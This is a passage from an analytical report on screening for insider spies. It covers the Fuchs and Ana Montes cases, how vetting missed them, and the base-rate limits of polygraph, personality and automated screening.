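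Communist ties also indicated more than a person's opinions, because the party connected sympathisers with Soviet intelligence. Fuchs made his first contact through a fellow communist. Soviet officers approached Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, knowing that he was both a communist and an important scientist. David Greenglass, a machinist who spied at Los Alamos, had joined the Young Communist League at 16. Barring people with a record of communist activity would have stopped several of the known atom spies, if investigators had found the records.

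The other reading is that communist belief was a weak predictor of espionage and officials were right not to treat it as proof. The Joint Committee noted that the United States still had tens of thousands of communists in 1951, but it could name only a handful of atom spies. Kassimeris and Price report that a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs received clearance during the war. Nobody has published a count of those who worked on the bomb, so the share who spied is unknown, but most of them never came under serious suspicion of espionage. A political test, like a debt check, would therefore flag mostly people who were not spies.

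Peierls's case shows how little an investigator could learn from a file. He was not a spy, but on paper he looked about as suspicious as Fuchs. He was born in Germany, had a Russian wife and had visited the Soviet Union in 1937. MI5 intercepted his letters in 1947 and found nothing of interest. It investigated him again in 1949, when he and Fuchs were the two suspects.

Closer surveillance did not reliably solve the problem, because watching a suspect who keeps his access protects secrets only if the watchers see him pass something on. History News Network's *The spy who started the Cold War* uses Soviet and MI5 files to identify Engelbert Broda, an Austrian scientist in the British project, as the source "Eric". MI5 suspected Broda, followed him and opened his letters, but never caught him.

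On balance, the evidence about Fuchs was too weak to show that he was a spy but strong enough to justify keeping him away from the most sensitive work. MI5 mostly asked whether he was likely to be spying, and said it had no sign that he was. Hughes took a better approach by weighing what Fuchs could do with his access if the doubts about him were right. About 200,000 people worked on the Allied project, and the Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping and vital information. Officials could have applied a stricter standard to those few hundred and left almost everyone else alone.

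The project could probably have done without Fuchs. He was an excellent physicist, but a senior engineer at the company that designed the diffusion plant told the Joint Committee that none of the British group's studies there had been vital to the plant's success. Barring everyone with similar associations would have harmed the project far more, because the few hundred people with the widest access included many of the scientists it needed most, among them Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs in 1943 would very likely have excluded Oppenheimer too.

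The standard would also have changed with foreign policy. The Joint Committee quotes the writer Rebecca West, who said that at the start of the war a British tribunal accepted Fuchs's party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi. Once the Soviet Union had become the main adversary, the same fact would have disqualified him. A political test reflects whom the government fears when it writes the rules, and staff hired under those rules may still be in their jobs when the government comes to fear someone else.

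After 1950 Britain introduced "positive vetting", a fuller investigation of people in about 1,000 sensitive posts. The rule was fairly narrow, but suspicion spread well beyond it. MI5 kept a file on Herbert Skinner, Fuchs's superior at Harwell, and his wife Erna until at least 1953, but found nothing incriminating. Harwell investigated members of Fuchs's old division and moved some to administrative jobs, while others left. One employee's wife recalled that anyone who had been seen reading the communist *Daily Worker* seemed to be marked for life. In 1951 the government cancelled the physicist Eric Burhop's passport shortly before he was due to visit the Soviet Union, and later gave him a new one with conditions.

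Stricter vetting may even have helped the Soviet Union. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, told Arnold in 1950 that his brother was a communist, but denied being one himself. The two men agreed that he should move to a university post. The FBI had found communist literature in his home in 1942, but its report did not reach MI5 until July 1950, and MI5 took no further action because he was already due to leave. That September he defected with his family. Kassimeris and Price note that nobody has found evidence that he passed on secrets before then. Pontecorvo later blamed the witch-hunts and the pressure of vetting for his defection. His account may be self-serving, but if it is true, the effort to prevent another Fuchs led a first-rate nuclear physicist to defect to the Soviet Union.

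## Ana Montes, a Cuban agent with an excellent record

Ana Montes worked for 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence on foreign armed forces, and she spied for Cuba the whole time. She joined no political party and had no family in Cuba, and the first investigators to look into her had only praise for her. Klaus Fuchs's file, by contrast, contained at least one accurate report of his politics. FBI agents arrested Montes on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty the following March, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023.

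Montes did serious harm. The Condor Years, a website, reports that she exposed at least four American agents in Cuba. The journalist Jim Popkin, interviewed in SpyCast's *Code Name Blue Wren* (2023), says she also named hundreds of other people who worked on Cuba for American agencies, although he knows of nobody Cuba arrested or killed as a result. Kilroy, a political scientist and former Army intelligence officer, mentions a suspicion that she told Cuba about the defences of a Salvadoran army base, which she had visited weeks before it was attacked, though she never admitted telling Cuba.

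The fullest account of how she kept her clearance is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). It draws on more than 250,000 pages of records and interviews with 78 officials and Montes herself. The public version is heavily redacted but still covers almost every security check she went through.

### Checks that relied on an old file

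Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in December 1979. The FBI finished a background investigation of her in March 1980, with entirely favourable results. People who knew her called her loyal, very moral and extremely independent. She became eligible for a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), a category of intelligence with extra restrictions on who may see it. Nothing suggests the FBI got this wrong, since Cuba did not approach her for another four years.

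Her views hardened while she was studying for a master's at Johns Hopkins's school of international studies in Washington. The Reagan administration was supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and Montes came to see this as a war on innocent people. In the summer of 1984, a fellow student who secretly worked for Cuba asked her to translate some articles about Nicaragua for friends. That December she had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence officer and agreed at once to help. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and applied to the DIA in June.

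Montes always insisted that the DIA job was her own idea, but during plea bargaining her lawyer said the Cubans had directed her to the agency and helped with her application. Either way, she was already a Cuban agent when she applied, and a first background investigation should have its best chance of catching an applicant who is already an agent.

In August 1985 the DIA's security staff reviewed the FBI's 1980 findings, interviewed Montes and raised no objection to hiring her. Her former supervisors praised her. Montes knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not give applicants a polygraph or psychological tests. She started work on 30 September with an interim Top Secret clearance, two days before the agency opened a new background investigation.

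That investigation was still under way in early 1986, when her office asked that she get SCI access immediately. The United States was running a large military aid programme in El Salvador, and the office had few analysts to cover it. In February the security staff waived the usual requirement for a completed investigation. They relied on the 1980 investigation, the interview and some partial records checks, which together were more than the rules required for a waiver. Such waivers were neither routine nor unusual.

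No one broke a rule at this stage, but officials' most thorough evidence was five years old and dated from before Montes studied at Johns Hopkins, met a Cuban officer or visited Havana.

### Doubts that officials recorded and set aside

The new investigation, which ended in June 1986, did raise doubts about Montes's loyalty. An official at the Justice Department had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. When an investigator asked her about this, she said that she was a loyal citizen, had never advocated overthrowing the government and had never belonged to a subversive group. She said she had criticised certain policies, as the Constitution entitled her to do.

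The official's accusation rested only on Montes's opinions, so a fair-minded adjudicator could hardly have rejected that answer. According to Popkin on SpyCast, the DIA knew about the accusation and discounted it. The interview may have made Montes harder to catch. She later told debriefers that she had learned from it to be more careful about voicing opinions at work.

The security staff had firmer evidence that she had been dishonest. On her application she had claimed a master's degree from June 1984. She had finished the coursework by then, but Johns Hopkins did not grant the degree until 1988, after she paid off a debt to the university. In their July 1986 evaluation, the staff raised several concerns, including falsification, and questioned her trustworthiness. Montes was still on probation. According to the Inspector General, an official ordered a written referral on 10 July to the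 personnel office, the general counsel and her managers so that they could consider firing her.

Officials could not agree whether her false claim was a security matter or a personnel matter. After some discussion and a few informal notes, the security staff took advice, dropped the formal referral and certified her for SCI access.

Her supervisor certified in writing in 1986, 1987 and 1988 that he knew of no reportable security problem. Under the regulation behind these certificates, supervisors had to look out for alcohol abuse, money trouble, arrests, mental and emotional problems, drug use and foreign contacts. Montes had foreign contacts every two or three weeks, but usually at weekends, and a supervisor had little chance of seeing them from the office.

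In 1991 Montes underwent the reinvestigation that the DIA required every five years. Five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. In the interview, which covered travel, drugs and money among other subjects, she admitted to another false statement on her 1985 application. She had reported using something, apparently a drug, once in 1979, when she had used it in 1982 as a federal employee. She said that she had feared losing the job and that the lie had bothered her ever since. Two days later she contacted the investigators with a further admission about her student year in Spain. She denied any involvement with a hostile intelligence service.

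The adjudicator who reviewed the case that October wrote that Montes seemed to have a tendency to "twist the truth" to suit her own needs and that her honesty was still some cause for concern. But the deception was six years old, so the adjudicator thought action against her was unlikely and hoped that the interviews had impressed on her how serious it was. Montes kept her access. A few months later she asked for her own security file under the Privacy Act. The DIA released the investigative material to her, and she passed a copy to Cuba.

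Montes passed a DIA polygraph in 1994, according to The Tico Times' *A most dangerous spy*, a reprint of a magazine article by Popkin. Examiners could not learn much from this failure, because the agency kept the charts for only 90 days. The Inspector General nevertheless recommended testing applicants before hiring them, partly to deter spies from applying. An earlier review had concluded that four other American spies would not have applied for jobs that required such a test. A polygraph requirement in 1985 might also have deterred Montes from applying to the DIA, but this is less likely because she later took a polygraph and passed.

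### A cause, a modest flat and a shelf of awards

Montes told debriefers that she had acted on moral grounds. She thought that the United States had backed the wrong side in Central America's wars and that Cuba needed her help to defend itself. In 1990 Nicaraguans elected a new president, which removed her original reason for spying, but she carried on. American troops had recently invaded Panama, and she feared that Cuba would be next.

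The available financial evidence supports this account. Montes said she would have refused any offer of pay, and the only payments Kilroy knows of covered her graduate school debt, a laptop and radio equipment. If that debt was the one to Johns Hopkins, Cuban money helped resolve one of the few financial questions in her file.

Officials who studied the case saw in Montes not only conviction but also immaturity and a desire to retaliate against authority. A secret CIA profile, quoted in The Tico Times, traces these traits to her father, who beat his children, and argues that the Cubans flattered her and exploited her psychological needs. A supporter of the critical-path model could reasonably call this a predisposition. But the psychologists wrote with hindsight, and an adjudicator in 1985 could hardly have refused someone a clearance because her father had been violent.

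The rest of the critical-path model fits her less well. She had no grievance against her employer and described her working conditions as superb. She was under the most strain in 1998, after more than 13 years of spying. The FBI had broken up a Cuban spy ring in Florida, and her handlers stopped contacting her for months. She had panic attacks and crying spells and sought psychiatric treatment. Her spying caused this stress, so no one could have used it as a warning in time to prevent the spying.

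Her managers had good reason to trust her. She lived alone in a modest flat, usually ate lunch at her desk and avoided office parties. The DIA promoted her repeatedly in her first three years and rated her highly. It gave her its Meritorious Civilian Service Award in 1990 and later picked her for a programme for exceptional analysts. In 1997 George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, presented her with one of the highest awards an American intelligence officer can receive. Outwardly, her ambition looked like anyone else's, but it served her cause. Peter Lapp, one of the two main FBI agents on the case, says in Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 2* that she was "laser focused" on building a career that would give her access to as much information as possible.

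The Inspector General contrasts her with two spies who worked for Moscow, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. Ames reportedly received up to $2.5 million over nine years, and Hanssen received more than $600,000 over three periods across two decades. The review found no credible evidence that Cuba had paid Montes anything close to those sums. It also found that greed, frustration over poor work, low self-esteem, recklessness and infidelity had not driven her. She shared the two men's poor interpersonal skills, sense of intellectual superiority and dour manner, but plenty of loyal analysts presumably have those traits too. One Defense Department counterintelligence official told the reviewers, "We only really catch the dumb spies", and added that they had caught Montes only through luck. Many others said much the same. The remark fits Hanssen less well, since he lasted for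 more than 20 years, but it describes the selection bias in the espionage data well.

### What colleagues and friends noticed

Many of her colleagues knew what Montes thought about Nicaragua and Cuba. The team that assessed the damage she did concluded that none of them, apparently, had found her views extreme enough to worry about. One senior supervisor knew that she leaned to the left and never questioned her loyalty. She also attended meetings of outside groups that debated policy on Cuba, and a supervisor defended this, saying that exposure to different ways of thinking makes a better analyst.

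One colleague did report her. On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The day before, American officials had met a delegation from a Washington think tank that had just visited Cuba, and Montes had arranged the meeting. Soon after the shootdown, a representative of the think tank told the press that the United States shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events with Montes's help. He had also heard that she had taken a phone call while on duty at the Pentagon during the crisis, become agitated and left early.

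He went to the DIA's security staff in April. An agent, Scott Carmichael, interviewed Montes in November, and she answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed what she said. Carmichael could not substantiate the allegation and closed the case. He told Popkin that he had thought she was lying and was left with a "nagging doubt", but he said this after her arrest.

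Her next five-year reinvestigation was under way at the same time. Investigators finished their part in December 1996, a month after Carmichael's interview, and adjudicators finished theirs by March 1997. Neither group noted any security concern. Over the next few years the DIA gave her access to several more highly restricted programmes.

Ana Colón, a friend outside the government, knew more about Montes than any of Montes's colleagues did. Colón, who had met Montes as a student in Spain, told Popkin that in 1985 Montes confided that she had visited Cuba and was about to join the DIA. Colón could not understand why someone with such left-wing beliefs would work for the military. Montes cut her off within days. An investigator who had found Colón that winter and asked about Montes's travels might have learned of the Cuba trip, which Montes had strong reason to hide. Investigators who rely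 on supervisors and current colleagues are unlikely to find a friend like Colón.

Four of Montes's relatives by blood or marriage worked for the FBI, and none of them knew she was a spy. Her sister Lucy, a translator who had helped expose the Cuban spy ring in Florida, told Popkin that she immediately believed the news of the arrest because it explained a lot. Before the arrest, she had known only that her sister was distant and rigid in her opinions.

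### How investigators identified her

Investigators started from Cuban communications. According to Popkin on SpyCast, the NSA decoded messages that referred to a well-placed "Agent S", and briefed the FBI in 1997 or 1998. The messages contained unusually specific clues, such as that the agent had bought a Toshiba laptop and had visited the American base at Guantanamo Bay within a period of a few weeks. But investigators could not tell from the messages which agency the spy worked for, and first thought the CIA was most likely. When they looked for records of flights to Guantanamo, they learned that the Air Force routinely destroyed them after six months.

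More than two years later the FBI still had no suspect. An NSA analyst who had worked on the messages lost patience and took the clues to the DIA without her superiors' approval. She did not know that the spy worked there. In September 2000 Carmichael and a colleague searched the agency's personnel and travel records for matches. The search produced more than 100 names, and after checking about 20 of them Carmichael came to Montes, whom he remembered from 1996.

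The FBI was not convinced at first, because the clues also fitted many other federal employees. Carmichael needed nine weeks to persuade the lead agent to open a full investigation. In November, when Montes was already a suspect, the National Intelligence Council, which advises the director of central intelligence, approved her for a research fellowship. In 2001 the FBI followed her, searched her flat under special legal authority and copied messages to and from Cuba off her laptop. It wanted more time to find her contacts. But most DIA staff did not know she was a suspect, and after the attacks of 11 September the agency picked her for a team that would assess bombing in Afghanistan. The DIA's director would not wait any longer.

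The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed the long delay on management indifference, rivalry between agencies, personal rancour and a poor understanding of who was responsible for what. It found at least 11 examples of indifference, but considered the agencies' work a model investigation once they had a suspect. It also suggested that the DIA lost time because it had no standard procedure for referring a suspect to the FBI. The DIA disputed this, saying that its agents had identified Montes on the day they learned the basic clues and that the FBI usually took eight or nine months to answer a formal referral.

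The FBI had a good reason to restrict the information, since a spy inside the intelligence agencies might have heard about the search and fled. But the secrecy also kept the clues from the people who held the records needed to match them to a suspect. Montes's personnel files had not exposed her as a spy in 15 years, but investigators used them to identify her quickly once they knew what to look for.

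### Who else a stricter screen would have removed

If the DIA had been required to dismiss any probationary employee who lied on an application, it would have removed Montes in 1986, less than a year after she arrived. Such a rule punishes real misconduct and does not require anyone to judge a person's beliefs. The Inspector General proposed a joint panel of personnel specialists, security officials, polygraph examiners and psychologists, and the DIA's director agreed in principle. The panel would also have helped, because in 1986 the case stalled between offices.

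The rule would also have removed an unknown number of loyal people who had listed a degree before earning it or misdated a youthful experiment with drugs. If the DIA had also applied it to experienced staff, they would have had good reason never to do what Montes did in 1991 and correct an old lie. The rule would have caught her for something that had little to do with Cuba, so another agent with the same convictions and an accurate application would have passed.

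A political test would have come closer to her real motive but done much more harm. Most of the students and professors around her at Johns Hopkins agreed with her about American policy in Nicaragua. Popkin says that three Cuban spies were at the school in the same period: Montes, the student who recruited her and a professor named Kendall Myers. Even so, excluding everyone there who shared their views would have deprived the government of many of its new specialists on Latin America, including people whose disagreement could have improved its analysis.

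The DIA could also have restricted her access in 1996 based on her colleague's report. He was right that she worked for Cuba, though nobody has shown that she was involved in the events that made him suspicious. But such reports are not always sincere. The Inspector General describes another warning, that the FBI was investigating Montes, which a DIA employee on loan to the FBI passed on only because he or she disliked her. The FBI was not investigating her at the time. If an agency took away access after a single unproven report, employees could end the careers of colleagues they disliked by making false reports.

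The DIA should have investigated further in 1996 before closing the case. Carmichael had a specific allegation, a suspect whose answers he doubted and an older finding that she twisted the truth. Together these could have justified discreetly checking her travel and contacts outside work, without taking away her clearance. This would have exposed far fewer loyal employees to suspicion than a political test, but it would have required experienced investigators, and the Inspector General found the DIA badly short of them.

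## Whether a polygraph or personality test could reveal intent

Ana Montes's file recorded her opinions and some old lies, but nothing about what she meant to do. A test that detected intent directly could have filled that gap. The polygraph is the best-known candidate. It records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions. The examiner checks whether the person reacted more strongly to the relevant questions than to comparison questions. In the late 1990s the US Energy Department began using it to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, and the dispute that followed led to a detailed scientific review.

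### The Energy Department's programme

In 1998 American officials received intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the Energy Department's laboratories. They suspected Wen Ho Lee, who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information.

Until March 1999, the Department of Energy used the polygraph only to investigate particular incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (February 2009). That month it began screening about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Congress extended the screening to 13,000 people that autumn and widened it again in 2000, and the department later estimated that the rules could cover more than 20,000. Many laboratory scientists objected that the test had no sound scientific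 basis.

The department commissioned a review of the evidence, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The reviewers concluded that polygraph screening gave the department "an unacceptable choice" between wrongly accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. The department at first proposed to keep screening anyway, and leading senators from both parties objected. In October 2006 it stopped screening people without a specific cause and expected to test only 2,000 to 2,500 people over the following year or so. Those causes included signs of secret foreign ties and random selection, so some people under no suspicion still had to take the test.

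### How a screening test makes mistakes

An examiner scores each polygraph chart, and the agency sets the threshold above which a score counts as deceptive. Lowering the threshold increases both the test's sensitivity, the share of deceptive people it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of truthful people it flags. The National Research Council calls a threshold that flags many people "suspicious" and one that flags few "friendly".

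The accuracy index measures how well a test separates liars from truthful people across all thresholds. Statisticians plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at each threshold and measure the area under the curve. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. The index is also the chance that a randomly chosen liar will score higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. A test with an index of 0.90 is right about 82 per cent of the time, not 90 per cent, when the threshold is set so that it does equally well on liars and truthful people.

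None of these figures tells an employer how likely a flagged person is to be guilty, because that also depends on the base rate. Bayes' theorem combines them:

share of flagged people who are guilty = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. b × s is the proportion of all staff who are guilty and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the proportion who are innocent and flagged.

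The National Research Council gives the example of an organisation with 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90. At the chosen threshold its sensitivity is 80 per cent, so it catches 16 of the 20 violators. Its false positive rate is about 16 per cent, so it also flags about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees. With b = 0.002, s = 0.8 and f = 0.16, the formula gives 0.0016 ÷ 0.1613, which means that about 1 per cent of the people the test flags are violators.

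The test is five times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one, so a flag raises the chance of guilt from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 100. That might justify a closer look at the person, but it would be a very poor reason to end their career.

At the same error rates, a hypothetical company that tested 2,000 employees, one of them a dangerous insider, would have a four-in-five chance of flagging the insider and would also flag about 320 innocent employees. Allowing for the chance that the insider passes, each flagged employee would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of being the insider. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about a sixth of its staff and still have a one-in-five chance of keeping the insider. A real American company could seldom run the test, because a 1988 law restricts polygraph screening by private employers.

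Supporters of the polygraph would dispute the error rates. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites 80 research projects since 1980 that it says show accuracy of between 80 and 98 per cent. But even a test that was right 98 per cent of the time about both liars and truthful people would flag about 40 innocent employees in the company of 2,000.

### Why a better test or a different threshold does not solve the problem

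A questionnaire, brain scan or computer program with the same error rates as the polygraph would flag the same number of innocent people, so the reviewers applied their conclusion to any test of similar accuracy.

A more accurate polygraph flags fewer innocent people for each guilty person caught, but a higher base rate of guilt reduces that number much more. The National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, gives the figures. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty and the sensitivity is 80 per cent, a test with an accuracy index of 0.70 flags 634 innocent people for each guilty one, and a test with an index of 0.90 flags 208. If half the people tested are guilty, as may be true of suspects in a criminal case, the better test flags only about one innocent person for every five guilty ones.

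An agency can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but it then misses more spies. The National Research Council shows the effect for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90:

| Sensitivity | Spies flagged | Spies who pass | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 340 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the most lenient threshold, the test gives the right answer for more than 99 per cent of employees, but eight of the ten spies pass. The share of correct results is a poor measure of a screening programme, because declaring every employee innocent without testing anyone would score even higher.

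Real programmes seem to have used lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported that 290 of the 8,784 people who took its counterintelligence tests, about 3 per cent, reacted significantly or provided substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said fewer than 1 per cent had results that remained unresolved. The National Research Council inferred that most serious spies would pass such tests. It thought Hanssen would probably have done considerable damage before being detected, even if he had taken three tests in 15 years of spying without trying to cheat.

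A lenient test can also do harm if officials trust it too much. The reviewers found a widespread belief in several agencies that passing the polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. Almost everyone passes a lenient test, including most of the guilty, so passing is weak evidence of innocence. An agency that relaxed its other precautions for people who had passed would make spying easier.

### How accurate the polygraph is

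The accuracy index of 0.90 in these examples is generous. The National Research Council analysed 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and found a median index of 0.86. Seven studies of real investigations had a median of 0.89. These results are much better than chance, but nearly all the research concerned a specific incident, such as a theft, about which the examiner could ask precise questions. The laboratory subjects were often students or military trainees with little to lose. The studies of real cases had other biases, such as examiners often knowing something about the case before the test. The council thought both kinds of study overstated accuracy in ordinary use.

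Screening is harder because the examiner does not know what, if anything, the person has done. An employee asked about ever having revealed classified information may worry about a badly wrapped report, while another forgets a similar lapse. Only four studies of screening met the reviewers' minimum standards. One of them, from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, had an index of 0.90. But in that study, examiners who had wrongly flagged a truthful person could look for an innocent explanation, and the researchers then dropped some of these people from the results. The only available study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It had an index of 0.81, but it did not meet the minimum standards, and its questions were about convictions, bankruptcy and marijuana, not spying.

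### Past acts, future plans and a clear conscience

Even a perfect lie detector would not necessarily reveal intent. The Energy Department's test asked about espionage, sabotage, passing classified information to unauthorised people and unauthorised foreign contacts. Its only question about intent was whether the person intended to answer truthfully. Someone who had decided to betray the laboratory but had not yet acted could have answered every question honestly.

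An examiner could also ask about plans, but many dangerous insiders form their plans only after they have joined or been promoted. Employers who test applicants have to infer future conduct from lies about past conduct, such as drug use. The National Research Council found no explicit theory of why such lies should predict that someone will later betray secrets.

It is also unclear whether a polygraph works on people who feel morally justified. According to one theory behind the test, lying causes psychological arousal, which causes the physical reactions on the chart. If the arousal comes from guilt, a person with a clear conscience might show little of it, but if it comes from fear of exposure, an idealist has as much to fear as a thief. Montes passed a polygraph in 1994, but one case is not enough to answer the question.

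Research on psychopathy gives some indirect reason to doubt that a clear conscience is enough to pass a polygraph. People with psychopathic traits feel little remorse, so they should find the test easier to beat if it depends on guilt. But two studies of prison inmates found no difference in how easily the polygraph detected lies by psychopathic and other prisoners. A third study, which used a mock crime, found no difference between psychopaths, alcoholics and other people. These studies were small and did not involve screening, and findings about psychopaths may not apply to idealists.

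Deliberate countermeasures may be a greater danger. People can consciously alter all the reactions the polygraph measures, and the reviewers thought people could probably learn to do so effectively. A foreign intelligence service can train its agents, and anyone with a serious plan has reason to practise.

### Deterrence, admissions and closer inquiry

Supporters can defend even an inaccurate polygraph as a deterrent. A person who believes it works may decide not to spy, or not to apply for the job. The reviewers heard that John Walker's Soviet handlers had told him to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph. They found no direct research on whether polygraph testing deters people in any setting, but considered deterrence plausible. In an appendix on the costs and benefits of testing, the National Research Council suggests that tests at unpredictable times would probably work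 better than tests at known intervals.

A polygraph requirement may deter people who act from ambition more than people who act from conviction, provided the organisation tests its leaders as well as its junior staff. Some people who act from conviction would accept prison for their cause, so the threat of punishment matters less to them. They still have a reason to avoid detection, since a spy in prison is no use to the cause, but they can look for an equally useful post that does not require the test. Someone who wants power has a career to protect and cannot easily turn down every senior post that requires a polygraph.

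The polygraph also leads people to admit things because they believe it can detect lies. In an experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi (1978), described by the National Research Council, researchers gave students advance information about how to answer a test. Under normal questioning, 1 of 20 students admitted having received it, compared with 13 of 20 when students were wired to a fake machine they believed was a lie detector.

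Admissions can also make a programme look more accurate than it is. Of the first 2,000 people the Energy Department screened, 85 had results that required further testing. All 85 admitted minor security lapses, and the department cleared them. Some officials took the admissions as proof that the test had been right every time. But the reviewers had repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a clearance has committed at least one minor lapse, so examiners might have obtained as many admissions from 85 people who had passed. If the aim was to find spies, and none of the 85 was hiding anything worse, all 85 results were false positives.

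A committed insider is likely to be harder to get a confession from than a student who has cheated on a test. Someone who thinks that confessing would betray a cause has a strong reason to keep quiet, or to confess only to something trivial. Several of the screening studies suggest that a trivial confession might work, because examiners could often tell that a person had lied but could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. An examiner might therefore press a spy about the wrong subject, hear about some small lapse and consider the matter closed.

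The polygraph is most defensible as a first step. Doctors use cheap, imperfect tests to decide who needs a more thorough examination, and the reviewers thought agencies should use polygraph results only this way, alongside other information. But screening this way creates many follow-up inquiries. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that the FBI took an average of 357 days to investigate and resolve employee tests that suggested deception or countermeasures. Meanwhile, some employees who could not pass several tests kept their access to highly sensitive information without the risk assessments that FBI policy required. At the CIA, several hundred unresolved cases once left the officers involved effectively suspended, sometimes for years, which devastated morale.

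Investigators making the closer inquiry must also recognise the insider. In the imaginary company, if they identified only half of the dangerous people the polygraph flagged, the combined sensitivity would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. With a high-functioning insider, investigators might do even worse. MI5 watched Fuchs for months in 1947 and found nothing, and Montes satisfied the DIA's investigator in 1996.

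The polygraph is more useful when investigators already have specific clues. At the error rates in the worked example, testing the roughly 100 people whom the DIA's records search produced in 2000 would have flagged about 16 innocent people and had a four-in-five chance of flagging Montes. Investigators could have looked closely at everyone flagged. They could also have asked about details that only the spy would recognise, a method that may be somewhat more accurate. But by then investigators had already narrowed the search, mostly by using intercepted messages.

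### Tests of personality

A personality test measures lasting traits that might make betrayal more likely, so it does not depend on catching a lie about a particular act. The Defense Department considered giving such tests to most or all applicants. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the published research and interviewed nine experts for the department in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*.

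They describe the link between personal predispositions and insider attacks as well established, but the evidence does not show how strong it is. They give no effect sizes and write only that the associations are "likely to be small on average". They compare the size of these associations to that of the link between intelligence and occupational success. A link of that size is useful for describing large groups but much less useful for picking out one person in thousands. Much of their evidence comes from studies of known offenders, which lack a comparison group, as the critical-path research does, and some of these studies probably cover the same people.

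The "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism come closest to a dangerous wish for power. Narcissists feel entitled to success and believe rules do not apply to them. Psychopathy involves low empathy, a lack of remorse and impulsiveness. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, and may be ambitious, charming and socially skilled. Psychopathy has had some success in predicting violence, and the three traits together have been linked to misconduct such as bullying and serious lying.

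An employer would still find these traits hard to use. Charm and ambition help people get promoted, and narcissism is common enough that Baweja and colleagues expect it to produce many false positives. Nobody knows what level of a trait should cause concern. The warning traits also include introversion, social isolation and poor social skills, so both shy and charming employees could attract suspicion.

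Research on successful staff is mixed. Baweja and colleagues cite work in which honesty, humility and conscientiousness were associated with less misconduct and more effective leadership. Choosing leaders for those qualities could therefore improve an organisation as well as protect it. But Baweja and colleagues also warn that screening out certain traits may exclude people who would do a particular job well under the right manager, and they cite a study of emotional detachment and rational decisions in people with psychopathic traits. An employer could reasonably treat a record of manipulation or contempt for rules as a reason not to promote someone, but a test score alone would be weak evidence.

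These tests are probably worse at finding people who act from conviction. No trait on the list reflects devotion to a cause, and some idealists may score well. Fuchs followed security rules scrupulously, and a questionnaire about conscientiousness might have made him look safer than his colleagues.

Applicants can also distort their answers. Baweja and colleagues cite an estimate that 24 to 50 per cent of job applicants do so deliberately to look better. Integrity tests, which ask about honesty or attitudes to misconduct, have the same problem because a dishonest applicant can usually guess the right answer. Some tests include scales that detect implausible patterns of answers, and the researchers recommend using these. But a scale that detects exaggeration will also flag many ordinary applicants who want the job.

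Another approach relies on a clinician's judgement. One interview procedure designed for security work takes three to three and a half hours per person, including scoring. Clinicians who tried it at the Energy Department thought it added something, but worried about how long it took. Assessing the imaginary company's 2,000 employees once would take 6,000 to 7,000 hours.

Baweja and colleagues concluded that it was too early for large-scale screening. They recommended starting with the posts that carry the most risk because of seniority or access to sensitive information, then using the results to choose a smaller group for fuller assessment. They also recommended reassessing employees when colleagues or supervisors raised concerns, since people change. This approach is sensible, partly because it limits false positives and covers senior staff.

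### Automated detection

Software can examine far more information than a clinician or a polygraph examiner, including messages, working hours and the files each person opens. It might detect a gradual change that no colleague would see. But more information does not remove the base-rate problem, and constant monitoring can make it worse because each day brings another chance of a false alarm. If a system wrongly flagged each innocent employee on one working day in 1,000, a company of 2,000 would have about two false alarms a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days.

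An earlier attempt at automation also shows why buyers should be careful with accuracy claims. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed a computer program to score polygraph charts and claimed success in tests on criminal cases. The National Research Council repeatedly asked for enough detail to check this and did not get it. The reviewers expected the program to perform markedly worse on new groups of people. They advised agencies to insist that developers test any such system on people whose data was not used to build it, and to ask for its sensitivity and false positive rate. An employer would need the same figures for software meant to identify disloyal staff, along with a realistic estimate of how many disloyal staff there are.

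Automated systems have a better chance when they look for a particular act. A rule that flags anyone who copies a restricted file without permission will produce fewer false alarms than one that looks for signs of resentment, if few honest employees have reason to copy such files without permission. But it detects a theft only once it has begun and, like the audits that could have exposed Leandro Aragoncillo, it misses people whose jobs already allow the act.

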